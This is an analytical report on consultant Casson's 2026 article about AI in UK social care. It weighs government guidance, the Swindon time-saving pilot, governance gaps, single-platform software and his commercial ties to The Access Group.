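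The Department for Education issued a second document, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), jointly with the health department on 20 November. It covers children's and adults' services and is mainly for councils. Its introductory page and press release do not mention the Oxford Project. The guidance itself may do so, but only the September document has a confirmed link to the project. The November guidance is also non-statutory, so it falls short of the "clear and enforceable guidelines" that the project called for in 2025.

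The Department of Health and Social Care's press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) puts time savings first. Its main example is a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63%. Writing up an assessment of someone's care needs went from four hours to an hour and a half, but the conversation with the person also shrank, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. If the lost hour was spent on note-taking, everyone gains, but it may have included time that someone with few visitors valued. The press release gives no figures on what people thought of the shorter conversations.

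## What does he do now, and what does he argue about AI in care?

The biography below Casson's May 2026 article, *From Promise to Practice*, describes him as the founder of Casson Consulting, joint coordinator of the Oxford Project and organiser of Care Perspectives, a series of roundtables run with The Access Group (Casson, 2026). The Access Group sells software to care providers and published the article on its website.

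He has had other roles, but the latest evidence for them is older. His GOLTC profile has the longest list of them. It is undated, but it refers to an article due out in November 2025, so he probably wrote it that autumn.

| Role | Latest source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, Casson Consulting | Casson | May 2026 |
| Joint coordinator, Oxford Project (now the AI In Social Care Alliance) | Casson | May 2026 |
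| Organiser, Care Perspectives | Casson | May 2026 |
| Adviser, Care England | GOLTC | About autumn 2025 |
| "Part of" the Digital Care Hub | GOLTC | About autumn 2025 |
| "Technology as Your Friend" expert, My Home Life England | GOLTC | About autumn 2025 |
| Advisory council, Social Care Foundation | GOLTC | About autumn 2025 |
| Chair, the Oxford Project's technology suppliers' group | GOLTC | About autumn 2025 |
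| Social care conference director, LaingBuisson | Institute for Ethics in AI | March 2025 |

The Oxford role is the best supported, since the institute still named him as one of the project's three hosts in October 2026. He may well still advise Care England and the others, because short biographies leave things out. The LaingBuisson post is more doubtful, since he dropped it from the long list he wrote in the autumn.

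Robert Kilgour founded the Social Care Foundation, a think tank. Damian Green, who chaired the earlier Public Policy Projects work, also chairs the foundation and wrote its report on reform. According to Care Talk's *UK think-tank calls for "radical and urgent reform"*, Green wants to end councils' role in funding and providing care, and to award people money after a standard assessment. Casson sits on the advisory council but may not agree with these proposals.

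### Care Perspectives and The Access Group

Casson describes Care Perspectives as a place for care providers, commissioners (the officials who buy care), system leaders and technology specialists to discuss what is happening in practice. He does not mention people who draw on care. They may have attended anyway, but the omission is odd for a coordinator of a project built on co-production. Access also ran four roundtables on care standards with the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a charity, and SCIE (2026) lists people who draw on care first among the participants.

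His connection with Access probably goes back some years. He told the story of his firm on Access's podcast, Redefining Care. The episode is undated, but it discussed how Covid-19 had pushed the sector towards digital technology.

### Starting with the problem

Casson opens his article by claiming that technology is "no longer optional in social care". This is too strong as a description of what providers do. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reported that 27% of respondents used no technology to deliver care and support, though some of them may have kept digital records, which the survey treated as business technology. Casson also writes that technology now shapes what commissioners and regulators expect, and that could be true even for a home that has none.

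His first piece of advice is to settle on values and goals before looking at products. A provider should ask what problem it is trying to solve, who benefits, what new risks arise and how staff will keep using their own judgement. Suppose a care home manager is offered a sensor that detects falls. On this advice, she would first find out who is falling and when. If most falls happen at bedtime, an extra member of staff for an hour at that time might do more good than the sensor.

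This is the most useful part of the article, because a manager can follow it without buying anything, and also the least disputed. Contributors to SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) also wanted providers and councils to start with the intended outcome and rely on professional judgement. Casson adds an example from his own consultancy, where the senior leaders of one organisation had what he calls "a healthy scepticism". He thinks leaders should use this scepticism to guide how they introduce technology, rather than as a reason to avoid it.

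### Does AI save staff time?

Casson also argues that AI should support staff, not replace them. He thinks it can already help them plan, decide what is urgent, find information and get through repetitive paperwork, while people still make the decisions. He warns that AI used badly can "distort practice and erode trust".

The government's September guidance says there is limited evidence for truly personalised AI care plans. This doesn't contradict Casson, who claims only that AI can support planning. But the guidance requires a member of staff to review the plan, which limits how much time a provider can save. A chatbot's draft might correctly record that a resident needs help with washing but omit that she insists on doing her own hair. Only someone who knows her would catch that, and checking properly takes time, so the apparent saving will be largest where reviewers are least careful.

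A survey published in October 2026 suggests this is a real problem. Lepone (2026), in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, reported that most of the 26 care leaders surveyed used AI daily and felt at least somewhat confident with it, despite little formal training. They also had new work, because someone had to check AI-generated information for errors, gaps and bias. Lepone gives no figure for the time this took, so AI may still have saved them time overall. Some respondents worried about privacy, relying too much on AI, and its effect on person-centred care.

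Twenty-six is a small number, and the leaders are probably not typical and may not know how much checking their care workers do. The Department of Health and Social Care wrote in the same autumn that many providers were still at an early stage and had not yet introduced any AI. Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders' experiences of using AI published* says the survey was run by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the Digital Care Hub, Care England and a company called Serene Care. Casson has worked with the first three, so the survey isn't a fully independent test of his views, though neither account names him as an author. The survey report also recommends more money for AI training, which could benefit organisations that support providers. The finding about extra checking seems more trustworthy, since it doesn't help anyone sell AI. The same team planned to publish a longer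 report, based on 20 interviews, later in 2026.

The article contains no measurements. Casson relies on what providers said at the roundtables, and he doesn't say how many took part, how he chose them or whether they were already Access customers. This matters because IMPACT's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026) records concerns about the quality and independence of the evidence for AI's benefits in care. A before-and-after count of hours in a few homes, including the hours spent checking, would support his case better than another roundtable.

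### Who sets the rules?

The care leaders struggled most with governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities for using AI safely. They found the requirements unclear, and many had written their own policies. They did not feel that regulators and commissioners were helping.

The regulator, CQC, has published some principles, but its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) describes them as a "high-level illustration" of what good use means for providers. A registered manager who wants to know whether an inspector will accept an AI-drafted care plan needs something more specific.

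Casson calls trust "infrastructure" and argues that openness, accountability and co-production make innovation last. He suggests that a software platform can build in much of the governance, through permissions, settings that the provider controls and clear use of data. This would help stop the wrong person from opening a resident's record, but the manager would still have to find out elsewhere what the CQC expects and who is to blame when an AI summary is wrong.

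### Joining up the systems

Casson writes that many providers use several digital tools that don't work together, so staff move between them and enter the same data more than once, and nobody has a complete view. He had fought the same problem over Capacity Tracker. Council directors see the problem too. In *Mission and Method*, a set of slides from the directors' association ADASS, Holmes (2026) ranks better exchange of data between health and social care third among the things that would most help technology-enabled care, after more funding and better digital skills.

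Providers have two main ways to fix this. They can buy a single platform that covers care records, staffing, quality and finance, or keep separate products that exchange data through common standards. In 2021 Casson argued for standards and wanted three competing suppliers' systems to feed one national dashboard. In 2026 he argues for a single platform, and for Access's in particular.

With a platform, staff learn only one system, and Casson says a provider can build up its use gradually. He doesn't discuss the drawbacks. A home that keeps its records, rotas and accounts with one company may find it hard to leave or to refuse a price rise. A platform also doesn't by itself connect the home to the hospital or the GP, which was the gap the directors had in mind.

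He doesn't discuss price either, although cost was one of the obstacles the 26 leaders named. Nuffield Trust's *Clear the fog* warns that providers in richer areas, where more residents pay for their own care, are more likely to be able to afford the best products. If AI does improve care, people in poorer areas could then fall further behind. The white paper Casson co-wrote noted the weak position of small providers, and a paragraph on this would have improved the article.

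### Data for learning, and what counts as value

Casson also hopes that technology can "make the invisible visible", meaning things that rarely show up in official figures, such as the emotional effort of care, a long relationship between a resident and a care worker, or a worker's sense that someone is not quite herself. A provider that brings together its care plans, incident reports and staffing data may notice patterns that no single system would show, such as a resident falling more often in the weeks when her usual care worker is away.

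His condition, which he says providers made clear to him, is that they should use the data for learning and not for surveillance. If staff think managers will use their notes against them, they will write to protect themselves. The condition seems right but is hard to keep, because the same record that helps a team learn from a fall can also show who was late answering the alarm, and a manager investigating neglect has to look. He doesn't mention that somebody also has to write down a hunch before software can find a pattern in it, which adds paperwork.

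Casson's warning about surveillance mostly concerns staff. For people who draw on care, he asks providers to be open about how they use and protect data. That openness would not give people a right to refuse, and sensors that monitor people were the most common care technology in the government's survey, used by 43% of respondents.

Finally, he argues that providers should judge technology by more than the money it saves. He would also count residents' quality of life and independence, staff wellbeing and retention, the organisation's ability to adapt, and whether the technology prevents problems elsewhere in the system. On this view, the Swindon pilot's shorter assessments are incomplete evidence of success until someone asks the people assessed what they thought. But he doesn't explain how to weigh these benefits against each other, and a provider close to bankruptcy may have little choice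 but to put savings first.

Casson's GOLTC profile lists an article for the *Journal of Dementia Care*, "The human-AI partnership in dementia care: navigating ethical frontiers", due in November 2025. It may discuss the ethics in more depth. The title fits his view that AI should work alongside people. That view is harder to apply in dementia care, because a person with dementia may be unable to consent to an AI tool or to notice that its account of her is wrong. Contributors to SCIE's report named both consent and mental capacity among their concerns.

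### The question of interests

Casson's article is partly an advertisement. He calls Access "well suited" to delivering several kinds of value at once, devotes a section to what his argument means for the company, and says it is heading in a responsible direction. The page ends with an offer of help from Access's team.

He discloses the connection in the text, where he refers to "Casson Consulting's work with The Access Group", and the biography mentions the roundtables. His GOLTC profile also states that he works with technology companies. It describes him as a "non affiliated independent consultant", which on an academic network's website probably means only that he doesn't belong to a university. He doesn't describe the terms of his work with Access, so there is no basis for assuming that the company paid him for the article.

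Most of the article's ideas also predate it. Casson was already saying in 2021 that technology should give carers time and start from the person receiving care, so he probably didn't get those views from Access. But the preference for a single platform is the idea most useful to Access, and he had argued for something closer to the opposite when he worked on Capacity Tracker.

This is more serious because he cites the Oxford Project's work on ethics in the article and signs it as the project's joint coordinator, so a care home manager could easily mistake his praise of Access for the project's endorsement. The biography omits his role as chair of the suppliers' group, where he may have some influence over what Access and its competitors promise to do. Nothing suggests that he has used that position to favour Access.

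The project took commercial interests into account by setting special terms for private technology companies on its steering group. But the Institute for Ethics in AI's white paper doesn't detail those terms or specify whether they covered consultants who, like Casson, work for such companies.

Casson is far from the only person in the sector with ties to both care providers and technology suppliers. The AI in Care Alliance, almost certainly the project's successor under another name, was a partner in techUK's training day for care providers in November 2026. The day promised a "vendor-neutral framework" for choosing AI and scheduled sessions by speakers from companies such as Ally Labs and Great Wave AI. It would be difficult to run such a day without suppliers, because they know how their products work. The alliance could publish a list of its coordinators' commercial clients, and Casson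 could disclose his role in the suppliers' group whenever he writes about a supplier.
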